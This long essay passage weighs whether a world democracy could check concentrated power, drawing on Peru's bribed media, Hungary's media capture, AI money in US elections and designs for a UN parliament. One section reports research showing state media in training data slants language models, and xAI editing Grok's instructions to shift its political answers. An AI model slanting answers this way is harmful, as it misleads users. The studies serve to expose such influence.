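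The ruling limits the police, but only narrowly. They already had a warrant in Chatrie's case, and the justices left a lower court to decide whether it was specific enough. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, quotes Justice Samuel Alito's complaint in dissent that nothing in the majority opinion would affect the outcome. The decision came seven years after the search. It also does not settle whether police need a warrant to analyse networks of street cameras, though the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told reporters that it "plants the seeds" for the argument that they do.

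Oversight can also fail in secret. The US National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years with the approval of a court that met behind closed doors. Congress ended the programme in 2015, but only after Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it to the press in 2013. An agency that needed fewer staff would have fewer people who could expose such a programme.

Companies can refuse to help with surveillance. In early 2026 Anthropic would not drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A divided federal appeals court upheld that decision in September. Dwarkesh admires the refusal but doubts such refusals will matter for long, because by 2028 a government could probably download a free model good enough to monitor camera feeds.

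National checks on surveillance therefore have a mixed record. They work best in countries where judges are independent and journalists can publish leaks, but the people who most need protection from their rulers live in countries without these safeguards.

### What a world authority could add

One country alone would struggle to control exports of AI surveillance, because buyers can turn to suppliers elsewhere. To trace these exports, Beraja and colleagues started from a list of sources on government purchases in 75 countries, which included sellers in Germany and Israel as well as China. A world law could forbid suppliers everywhere to export to police forces that answer to no independent court. It would work better for cameras and chips than for software, which is easy to copy. It would not affect governments that buy from their own companies, as the Chinese police did.

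To restrain a government like that, a world democracy would need a court where individuals could sue their own rulers. The nearest existing model is the European Court of Human Rights. In 2015 it ruled that Russia's system for intercepting phone calls violated the right to privacy. Roman Zakharov, the editor who brought the case, could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone, but the court did not require such proof, which people under secret surveillance can rarely provide. In 2021 the court also ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications. But Russia left the court's jurisdiction in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A world court would face the same problem unless it had inspectors who could examine surveillance systems and a way to make powerful governments obey.

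A world authority might also want its own surveillance systems, to find groups secretly building weapons or planning a coup. This would be much more dangerous, because whoever captured those systems might use them to rule permanently. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, before the Wall closed the last easy route out, but people fleeing a world authority would have no other country to go to. It would be safer to let the authority inspect the things a small group would need in order to dominate others, such as data centres and weapons factories, and forbid it to collect records on ordinary people. Anyone who seized control of it would then not inherit files on eight billion people, though the authority would have to rely on whistleblowers and national police to warn it of some plots, and would probably miss a few.

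## Control of the media and the buying of political institutions

A ruler who fails to stop an opposition from forming can still keep it from winning, for example by leaving the courts, the parliament and the press in place and bribing the people who run them. Outsiders rarely see evidence of such deals, but in Peru the man who paid the bribes kept receipts.

### What Peru's institutions cost

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990. Two years later he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections resumed in 1995, but his secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, was bribing judges, politicians and the press. Montesinos made those he bribed sign contracts and receipts, and he filmed them taking the money so that he could threaten anyone who later turned against him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the bribes he paid between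 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was a third term for Fujimori.

| Recipients | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no figures for 26 of them. Altogether the bribes came to about $3.5 million a month, or 13 cents per Peruvian. Montesinos could easily afford this. His bookkeeper said that by 2000 the intelligence service was taking in $8 million to $9 million a month, and Congress did not supervise its budget.

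The contracts were specific. One congressman promised to change parties for five years and take instructions directly from Montesinos. Channel 2 agreed to let him review each day's news before it went out, and to broadcast nothing about election candidates without his written approval. A tabloid earned $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline it ran for him.

McMillan and Zoido think Montesinos paid television owners much more than politicians and judges mainly because a single channel could do damage on its own. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to switch sides and five more to stay in their parties as informants, and he could ignore the other 52. He needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. More politicians and judges were for sale than he needed, so none of them could ask for much.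 But he had to buy every widely watched channel, because any one that refused could tell the whole country what he was doing. Television owners were also richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have impressed them, though their companies were deep in debt, which should have made them cheaper to buy.

Suppose, for illustration, that each media channel has a 90% chance of accepting a bribe and that the owners decide independently. The chance that all of them accept is 59% with five channels but only about 0.5% with fifty. Enlarging a parliament doesn't give the same protection, because the briber still needs only a majority.

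Television could also help citizens coordinate protests. A citizen who learns of a government crime has little reason to protest alone, and may stay at home even if everyone else has learned of it too. When a popular channel broadcasts the story, viewers know that many others have seen it, and each can expect others to join a protest. McMillan and Zoido therefore argue that controlling the judges was worth nothing to Montesinos unless he also controlled the media, while controlling the media was worth something by itself and more if he also controlled the judges.

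Montesinos could limit what he paid in bribes because he could also use force. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for a veto over his news programmes. In 1997 his channel reported on torture by the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government then stripped Ivcher, who was born in Israel, of his Peruvian citizenship. Because foreigners could not legally own a television channel, a compliant judge handed control to friendlier shareholders. The affair led to demonstrations in Lima and condemnation by the US House of Representatives, so the government could not do this often.

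Montesinos left alone one cable outlet, Channel N, which had only tens of thousands of viewers. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper whose owners may have valued its reputation too much to sell. On September 14, 2000, an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, held a press conference and played a stolen video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to change parties. Channel N showed it over and over. Montesinos threatened the other channels' owners, but they soon showed it too, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. More than 1,400 people later faced criminal charges.

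McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government. This method is generally sensible, since a briber with his own money and freedom at stake has good reason to work out who could hurt him. But the bribes reflect what Montesinos believed, and he was wrong about Channel N. Their size also depended on how easily he could replace someone. By 1997 Fujimori had put 73% of the judiciary on provisional terms that let the government dismiss them, so judges were cheap to bribe even though their decisions were important. Judges approved the seizure of Ivcher's channel, and judges on the elections board allowed Fujimori to run for a third term that the constitution forbade.

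### How much a free channel changes votes

*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) provides a more direct measure by comparing places in Russia with and without access to the television channel NTV during the parliamentary election of December 1999. NTV was then the only national channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of the population could receive it. It used transmitters that the Soviet Union had built for an educational channel, so whether a town got the signal had little to do with its politics, once researchers allowed for differences such as population and income.

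Where people could watch NTV, the government's party, Unity, got 8.9 percentage points less of the vote, a very large effect given that it won about 23% nationally. The main opposition parties together got 6.3 points more, and turnout was 3.8 points lower. In a survey, people who watched NTV were also more likely to vote for the opposition, even compared with non-viewers who had the same voting intentions a month earlier.

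NTV was not neutral, however, because its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, had political allies of his own. The study therefore measures the effect of giving voters a second news source backed by powerful people, which might be no more honest than the first. Unity was also only a few months old, and voters may be easier to sway about a party they barely know. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV, and after that no national television channel was a threat to the government.

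One more channel makes less difference in a country that already has many. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) estimated that the arrival of Fox News, a conservative channel, in American towns raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. That could decide a close election, but it is less than a tenth of the effect in Russia. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the comparison fits what happened in Peru, where an independent broadcaster was most dangerous to the government when it was the only one left.

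### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Hungary's government gained much of its control over the media legally and in public, whereas Peru's relied on secret crimes that a video could expose. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in 2010 and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which let it rewrite the constitution on its own. It put a council of its own nominees in charge of media regulation. Businessmen close to the party bought newspapers, websites and broadcasters, and in 2018 they donated more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. The government exempted the merger from competition review.

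State advertising helped pay for this system. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) studied outlets that gained or lost an owner with government connections. State advertising moved sharply towards the connected outlets, and those outlets reported less on government corruption. Ordinary marketing can't easily explain the shift in advertising, because a newspaper's readers don't change overnight when its owner does. Montesinos had used state advertising in the same way, so taxpayers funded propaganda in both Peru and Hungary.

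Fidesz also changed the election rules. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, with more than half elected from single-member districts whose boundaries it had redrawn. Votes that a winning district candidate hadn't needed now counted towards their party's national list. In 2014 Fidesz got 45% of the list vote and 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

Hungary's election of April 12, 2026 was still unequal. News coverage favoured the ruling party, including on the public broadcaster, and governing parties had chosen most members of the National Election Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's ruling party gained amid uneven playing field, Council of Europe finds*. But candidates could generally campaign freely, and election day was orderly. Turnout reached a record 79.56%. The opposition party Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won easily, and power changed hands peacefully.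 In *Hungary's parliamentary elections*, observers from the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, concluded that citizens had broken through "a captured system".

Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) gives Tisza 53.2% of the vote and 141 seats, or 71% of parliament. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an advocacy group's review of the campaign, gives the same number of seats but 55.3% of the vote, perhaps because Hungarians cast two votes, one for a local candidate and one for a party list. The electoral rules that had increased Fidesz's share of seats in earlier elections also increased Tisza's. Under a purely proportional system, Tisza would have won 106 to 110 seats, enough to govern but well short of the 133 needed to change the constitution.

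D-Hub attributes the victory largely to organising in person. Magyar, a former Fidesz supporter, visited more than 700 towns and villages, and over 2,500 semi-autonomous local groups campaigned for him. This helped the campaign get around the captured media, since a government can't easily control face-to-face conversations. Fidesz also used propaganda made with AI, but still lost. The economy had also stagnated for years, and voters might have removed a less entrenched government much sooner.

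Komarova (2026), in *Hungary*, reports what press-freedom organisations found when they visited six months after the new government took office. The government had abolished the state fund that employed the public broadcaster's staff and controlled its budget, restored the independence of the national news agency, and dismantled the central office that distributed state advertising. Media ownership remained concentrated, though, and independent outlets still needed money to survive the change.

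With only an ordinary majority, Tisza would have faced Fidesz appointees in the courts and the presidency, and many laws that only two-thirds of parliament can change. Its two-thirds majority overcame these obstacles but gave it the same unchecked power that Orbán had used. D-Hub asks how much freedom defenders of democracy should allow Tisza while it dismantles the old system, and whether Tisza will then reform the rules that benefit it. Tisza has promised to spend a year to eighteen months drafting a new constitution with citizens, then hold a referendum.

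Hungary shows that voters can reverse even deep capture if officials still count the votes honestly, the opposition can organise, and the losers leave office. This took sixteen years, and the opposition lost three elections before it won. Hungary is only one country, and Orbán never had the kind of power that premise 1 describes. He needed workers, taxpayers and police officers, and Hungary's economy badly needed EU money. A ruler with an automated police force could stop the village meetings without relying on officers to obey.

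### Money and policy in the United States

The rich can also capture political institutions without a strongman. In an established democracy, they can legally fund campaigns and lobbyists, which may lead governments to follow their wishes instead of everyone else's.

Gilens and Page made the best-known attempt to measure this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against the change. Then they checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

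On their own, the preferences of middle-income people predicted policy reasonably well. But when Gilens and Page put the preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups into one statistical model, the estimated effect of middle-income people's preferences fell to 0.03, practically zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. When a fifth of affluent people supported a change, the government made it about 18% of the time, and when four-fifths did, about 45%. Newspapers reported the study as showing that America was an oligarchy.

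The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent people usually want the same things. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.78, so it is hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulated data to show that the original method could miss real influence by the middle. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

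Gilens and Page anticipated part of this. They pointed out that ordinary people will often get what they want if richer people want it too, but that this gives them no power of their own. That is a fair point, since a group that wins only when someone stronger agrees will lose when they disagree. However, the study can't establish that ordinary Americans get their way only when richer people agree. A reasonable reading is that the affluent have somewhat more influence, but the data can't show how much more.

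The test also provides very little evidence about the people who matter most for concentrated power. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which two well-paid teachers could earn together, and people at that level don't own newspapers or AI companies. A survey is nearly useless for finding out whether a few hundred billionaires can buy the policies they want, because hardly any of them are in it.

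The American system is also much better at blocking change than at making it. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This helps anyone with money who wants to prevent a law.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 congressional elections tested how far the AI industry could buy a favourable legislature. Much of the industry's money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wanted light national regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its rival, Public First, wanted stricter rules, and Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that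 Public First's political group had raised.

Leading the Future planned advertisements about jobs and immigration that might not mention AI at all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Cryptocurrency companies had used this approach successfully in 2024. Donors can help elect a politician by advertising on issues voters care about, then expect the politician's support on an issue that voters hardly notice.

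Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. He lost his primary in June, even though his side had more AI money behind it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending for him at $15 million and the spending against him at $8 million. Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

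In November, 41 of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, with two races still undecided when the results were reported. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won. These figures are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Some of its winners also disagreed with its donors. Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation after the group had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him.

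Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than both groups. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Two-thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. Money evidently can't buy the outcome when an issue is this prominent and the public is this hostile.

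That supports premise 2's critics, who think national checks can cope. But donors can still gain from an election they lose. A federal law has to pass both chambers and escape a presidential veto, and as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out, regulating AI takes 60 votes in the Senate. A donor who wants no new law needs only 41 senators. And although the two AI networks disagreed about regulation, AI companies or their investors funded much of both, so the network that favored regulation also depended on part of the industry it wanted to regulate.

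### Governments and owners inside AI systems

People increasingly get news and political information from AI systems, so whoever influences those systems could influence many readers at once. Governments can influence the systems without changing the software, because language models learn from text on the internet and governments write a lot of it.

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

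They then trained an open model, Llama 2, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models showed a similar slant. Human judges who did not know which answer was which rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons.

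Across 37 countries, the less free a country's press was, the more favourably models answered questions about its government in that country's language. Other differences between the countries could explain some of that pattern, but the Llama experiment shows that training on state media is enough to produce the effect. Solomon Messing, a co-author, repeated the tests on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The newer models had also memorised more of the state's phrases. Small languages are the most exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available in Uyghur, the language of a people whom China's government has imprisoned in large numbers.

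A company's owner can act more directly. Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which follows written instructions that xAI can change in minutes. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive instructions xAI used in 2025. By July 11, its answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, sometimes after Musk complained publicly, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

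In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six companies' systems, using scripted users who differed only in the politics they revealed. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with everyone, Google's refused to take a side, and Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. An earlier version of Grok had agreed with liberals too. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held the same position regardless of the user's politics.

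Media owners don't always get, or seek, all the favourable coverage they might want. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Nine in ten Republican biographies read as if a more conservative author had written the Grokipedia version, compared with only about half of the Democratic ones. But this mostly reflected the politicians' own views, since Grokipedia shifted biographies of the most liberal politicians to the left and those of the most conservative to the right. Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 got no measurable extra help, though there were only 27 of them, so the test could have missed a modest favour.

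These studies show that influence takes few resources, though none shows that an AI system changed an election. Montesinos had to pay every major television owner each month and watch their broadcasts to make sure they obeyed, whereas the owner of a popular AI system can change the answers it gives millions of people by editing a paragraph. Only a few companies make the leading systems, so there are few that could refuse to cooperate. Because AI answers are private and vary from one user to another, even an honest system would be worse than Channel N at letting people know that everyone else had seen the same video.

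### What a higher authority could correct

International courts ruled on two of these cases, but too late. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held a hearing on Ivcher's television channel, and Fujimori responded by withdrawing Peru from its jurisdiction. The court ruled for Ivcher in 2001, after a stolen video had already brought down Fujimori's government. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had jailed NTV's owner partly to make him sell the channel. Gazprom had controlled NTV for three years by then, and it kept the channel after the ruling.

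The European Union had a stronger tool in Hungary, because it could withhold money. It could not use its most severe penalty, suspending a member's voting rights, because every other government must agree and Poland's government protected Hungary for years. In 2022 the EU froze billions of euros over corruption and the loss of judicial independence. A year later it judged Hungary's reforms sufficient to release about $12.1 billion (Los Angeles Times, *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms*, 2026). That decision came a day before a summit at which the EU needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the European Commission over the release.

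Fakti.bg's *Historic day for Hungary* reports that the EU was still withholding around €18 billion when Orbán lost, roughly 8% of Hungary's annual output. Within weeks, Magyar's government agreed to join the EU's prosecution service, strengthen its anti-corruption authority and revise the rules on public contracts, according to *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (Pala, 2026). On May 29 the EU announced it would release €10 billion in pandemic recovery money and €4.2 billion in development funds, with another €2.2 billion to follow after further reforms. The EU formally ended the anti-corruption curbs in October, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026).

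The money did not make Orbán restore the courts or the press in more than three years. It probably helped his opponents, since Magyar campaigned on better relations with the EU while the economy was stagnating, but nobody has measured how many votes it won them. The effect on the new government is clearer, because the money gave it a strong reason to carry out reforms quickly and an outside body was checking them. The EU also acted late, after sending Hungary money for twelve years while Fidesz was taking over the media. An authority that had made payments conditional in 2011 would have faced a much weaker opponent.

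A world democracy could copy this approach where a government depends on its funds, and it might have caught Montesinos if it had been able to audit secret budgets as a condition of lending. It would have little leverage over the United States, where much of the money and most of the AI companies are, because the US government pays into international organisations and doesn't depend on their funding. To correct capture there, a world authority would have to control something Americans could not do without, such as access to foreign markets or the equipment for making advanced chips. AI companies would then have good reason to spend on its elections too.

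## What a world democracy would look like and how votes would be shared

The international courts that condemned the seizure of television channels in Peru and Russia had no police to enforce their return, and in Hungary the EU could only withhold money. Premise 3 is that a world democracy with the right powers could do better. Whether it could depends on its design, because "world democracy" can mean anything from treaties among elected governments to a state with its own army. One of Forethought's scenarios is a good test of these designs. In it, a company has automated its research, pulled years ahead of its rivals and begun building robot factories, and its own government is either too weak to stop it or is helping it.

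### Four designs

The least ambitious design, which Koenig-Archibugi calls a confederation of democracies, leaves world affairs to national governments. Each country is a democracy whose government signs treaties, and voters who dislike a treaty can vote the government out. This design would restrain a powerful company if the company's home government wanted to enforce the treaty, since that government has police, tax inspectors and export controls. If the home government is helping the company, the other members can only withhold trade, chips or money. A member can also leave, as Russia left the European Court of Human Rights.

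Treaties differ in how much they bind governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes delegation, in which a government hands over a task but may keep a veto, from pooling, in which a majority can overrule a government. Only pooling would constrain a government that objected. The encyclopedia also notes that only about half of the world's states are democracies, so a treaty-based system would leave much of humanity without a voice.

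The political theorists David Held and Daniele Archibugi developed cosmopolitan democracy, which would add a global parliament, stronger international courts and a constitutional rule of law to the existing states. It stops short of a world government, and Held wrote that it "does not call for a diminution per se of state power". In the test case, the parliament could outlaw what the company was doing and a court could find the company guilty, but a national police force would have to enforce the judgment. Postcolonial critics object that the plan exports a Western form of democracy. Others ask who would bring the plan about, since bodies such as the International Monetary Fund would have to give up some of their control.

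Koenig-Archibugi defines the universal republic as a democratic, federal state that aims to include everyone. Its central government could not take over the powers of national and local governments on its own authority. Citizens would also have a direct relationship with the republic, without going through their national governments. In the test case, the republic could therefore tax the company, send in inspectors and arrest its executives without first asking the home government.

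This is the only one of the four designs that includes the power to coerce by definition. But Koenig-Archibugi leaves the division of powers to the people who draft the constitution. If they left AI and weapons to the member countries, the republic would be no better than a treaty at stopping the company. To satisfy premise 3, the republic would at least have to be able to tax very large companies, inspect and close data centres and weapons factories, and command enough force to protect its inspectors. Even if Koenig-Archibugi's forecast that such a state could last is correct, the state might not have these powers.

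Supporters of polycentric democracy want people to have more say in many separate places, including trade negotiations, standards bodies and the supply chains of large companies, with no central authority. Some, such as the political theorist John Dryzek, put most weight on reasoned argument among the people a decision affects. Independent evaluators, trade unions and user groups might each have some influence over an AI company. They could expose what it was doing, but none of them could order it to stop. A company would find it hard to bribe so many separate bodies, but it would not need to if it could safely ignore them.

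Koenig-Archibugi's main objection to polycentric democracy is that preferences can be "nonseparable", meaning that what people want on one issue depends on what happens on another. Suppose most people would accept strict limits on AI companies, but only if armies faced the same limits, because otherwise armies would end up with the best systems. If one body regulates companies and another regulates armies, the first may impose limits while the second refuses, which is the outcome most people like least. A single parliament could avoid this by voting on both together.

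### A parliament for the United Nations

Campaigners have developed detailed plans for one first step towards a world democracy, a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly. The idea dates back to the UN's founding in 1945, when the British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin called for a study of a house "directly elected by the people of the world". *A United Nations Parliamentary Assembly* (Brauer and Bummel, 2020) proposes a modest start that would lead in stages to a directly elected world parliament.

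The easiest legal way to create a world assembly is through Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets the General Assembly set up subsidiary bodies. Each government has one vote there, and none has a veto. But the General Assembly can do little more than make recommendations to governments, and it can't give a subsidiary body powers it lacks. An assembly founded this way could hold hearings, question officials and pass resolutions, but nobody would have to obey it. Falk and Strauss, in *World Parliamentary Assembly*, describe an interim version that would act as an advisory "second chamber". Binding powers would require an amendment to the Charter, which needs approval from two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Strauss has also suggested that 20 or 30 countries could found an assembly by a separate treaty, but its decisions would bind only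 those countries.

Supporters expect a world democracy to develop gradually. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has outlined stages that include a network of regional assemblies, then a committee that advises the UN General Assembly, then a consultative assembly of national delegations. Democracy Without Borders, which runs the main campaign, proposes an assembly made up at first of members of national parliaments. Voters would eventually elect all its members directly, and it would gain powers as it became more democratic.

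The fullest design is in the Global Governance Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*, part of a plan to rewrite the Charter. The assembly would have up to 600 members for its first ten years and up to 800 after that. Every country would get at least two seats, and none could have more than a tenth of the total. In the Forum's example, the number of seats depends on a country's population, P:

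seats = 0.0037 × P^(1/2.5), rounded, with a minimum of 2

For India's 1.4 billion people, P^(1/2.5) is about 4,550, which gives 17 seats. China would also get 17, the United States 9 and Iceland 2. This is a strong form of *degressive proportionality*, in which bigger countries get more seats but fewer per person. In the Forum's figures, the 114 countries with two seats each have 5.7% of the people and would hold 38% of the seats, while China and India together have 35.8% of the people and would hold 5.7%.

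The UNPA Campaign's *How many seats would go to country X, Y, Z?* defends this kind of compromise. It calculates that if seats were strictly proportional to population, China would hold about 20% and India 17%, while the 128 least populous countries together would hold about 8%. It considers models with 700 to 900 members in which China's share falls to between 3% and 10%.

Dictatorships are a harder problem. If a government refuses popular elections, the Forum would let its parliament choose the delegates, provided they reflect the parties in that parliament. Delegates could not take instructions from their governments. The campaign also proposes secret ballots and possibly a ban on recalling delegates mid-term. These rules might help in a country with a weak but real opposition, but they would do very little in a one-party state. The Forum admits that delegates from the most authoritarian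 countries might barely differ from the regime. Secret ballots would stop a dictator or a briber from checking how a delegate voted, but they would also stop voters from checking.

Most of the assembly's powers would be advisory, even under the Forum's rewritten Charter. It would share oversight of the UN's budget, and governments would have to report on what they did about its recommendations. There are two exceptions. The General Assembly and the new assembly could together pass binding resolutions in an emergency that threatens human survival "in whole or in part", if four-fifths of each body agreed. They could also override a Security Council veto with two-thirds of each.

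The emergency power would be hard to use against the company in the test case. If every government voted, 39 could block a resolution in the General Assembly, and more than twice that many governments are undemocratic. The International Court of Justice would also review such resolutions, and a home government that was helping the company could argue there that the company did not threaten human survival, even if it threatened people's freedom. The power to override vetoes is more promising. If the United States vetoed sanctions on an American company, 129 governments and 400 delegates could overrule it. But the United States would first have to agree to a Charter that allowed this.

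The assembly has wide support, but mostly from people who can't create it. By December 2025 more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries had backed the campaign, and both the European and Pan-African parliaments have endorsed the idea. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, said in September 2025 that she found the idea attractive, according to the UNPA Campaign's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body*. In 2005 the head of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, favoured more parliamentary involvement but wrote that a separate assembly made little practical or political sense.

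### The European precedent

Campaigners who expect an advisory assembly to gain power usually cite the European Parliament, which Democracy International's *A UN Parliamentary Assembly* uses as a reference point. When the Parliament began in 1952, national parliaments appointed its members and it could do little but advise. Europeans first elected it directly in 1979. A series of treaties then increased its powers until it passed most EU laws jointly with the member governments. The Global Governance Forum thinks the Parliament's position as the only EU body with a mandate from citizens helped it demand more power, because governments could answer complaints about the EU's lack of democracy by strengthening it.

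The European Parliament is now the only transnational legislature with both direct elections and real lawmaking power, and its laws can affect companies far outside Europe. In 2024 it and the member governments passed the AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or $3 billion for a company with $100 billion in sales. That is a serious penalty for a company that wants European customers, but one that expected to dominate the world economy might pay the fine or leave the market, and the EU has no army to force it to comply.

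The Parliament also lacks some powers that national parliaments usually have. In general, only the Commission can propose laws, and the Parliament has little say over taxes or foreign policy. Even after seventy years of growth, it falls well short of what premise 3 requires.

There are two reasons to doubt that a UN assembly would grow in the same way. The founding members of the European Community were all democracies, so they could hold the elections once they agreed to them. They had also already given the Community power to make binding rules, with a court to interpret them, so the Parliament gained influence by taking a share of existing powers. At the UN, most of the binding power belongs to the Security Council, whose permanent members can protect their position with vetoes, so an assembly would have to help create new powers before it could share them.

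### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly could represent people without elections. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them information and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. This would avoid one problem from Hungary and the United States, because there are no campaigns to fund and nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. An assembly could also include people from a dictatorship without an election there, though the dictator would have to let them take part.

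The first global attempt, in 2021, brought together a hundred people, who wrote a declaration on the planet's future. The UN secretary-general praised the project, and the organisers presented the declaration at a UN climate conference, but it had no effect on decision-makers, according to Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026).

A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly met for the first time on January 17, 2026. An algorithm picked points on a world map, giving more weight to places with more people and slightly more to regions that climate change threatens. *Climate and food from a global perspective* explains that local organisations then looked for possible participants near each point, and the organisers selected 105 of them. The members came from 60 countries and met online twice a week for seven weeks, Democracy Without Borders reports. The three-hour sessions gave each member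 about 42 hours to consider the subject, far more than most voters spend on any one policy.

That round was about climate and food. DeSmog's *As the UN General Assembly Turns 80* (2026) reports that the organisers planned discussions on AI for later in the year. Governments began their own talks first, when the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva in July 2026 with an equal seat for every government. It drew on more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments put building up their countries' own abilities first in these submissions, while most other groups put safety first. This difference suggests that a body of citizens might set different priorities from a body of governments, although the other groups were organisations and volunteers, so their answers don't show what the public wants.

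Several groups want to connect the two. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists options including citizens' panels before each AI summit and a global assembly accompanied by local ones that communities run. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign sent the UN recommendations for its next dialogue in July 2026. The Orbital's *New Report* summarises a report proposing that the General Assembly use Article 22 to make global citizens' assemblies a permanent part of the UN. These assemblies would still be advisory, for the same legal reason as a parliamentary assembly.

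An advisory body might be enough if AI companies and governments already wanted to slow down. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that they do. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each is tempted to chase a hare because the others might do so first. The hunters need good reason to trust each other, but they don't need a ruler. Landemore and Tang think such trust requires inspections and a witness whom all sides believe, and they propose a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

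Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag that escapes is worth nothing. A hunter should stay if there is more than a 30% chance that all the others will. If a hunter thinks the chance is lower than that, a trusted assembly could raise the estimate above 30%. Now suppose one hunter is a company or country that would gain 20 by running off alone, because a lead in AI would let it dominate the rest. That hunter will run even when certain that the others will stay, so reassurance won't help. People who worry about concentrated power have this second kind of hunter in mind, and stopping one requires a body that can give orders.

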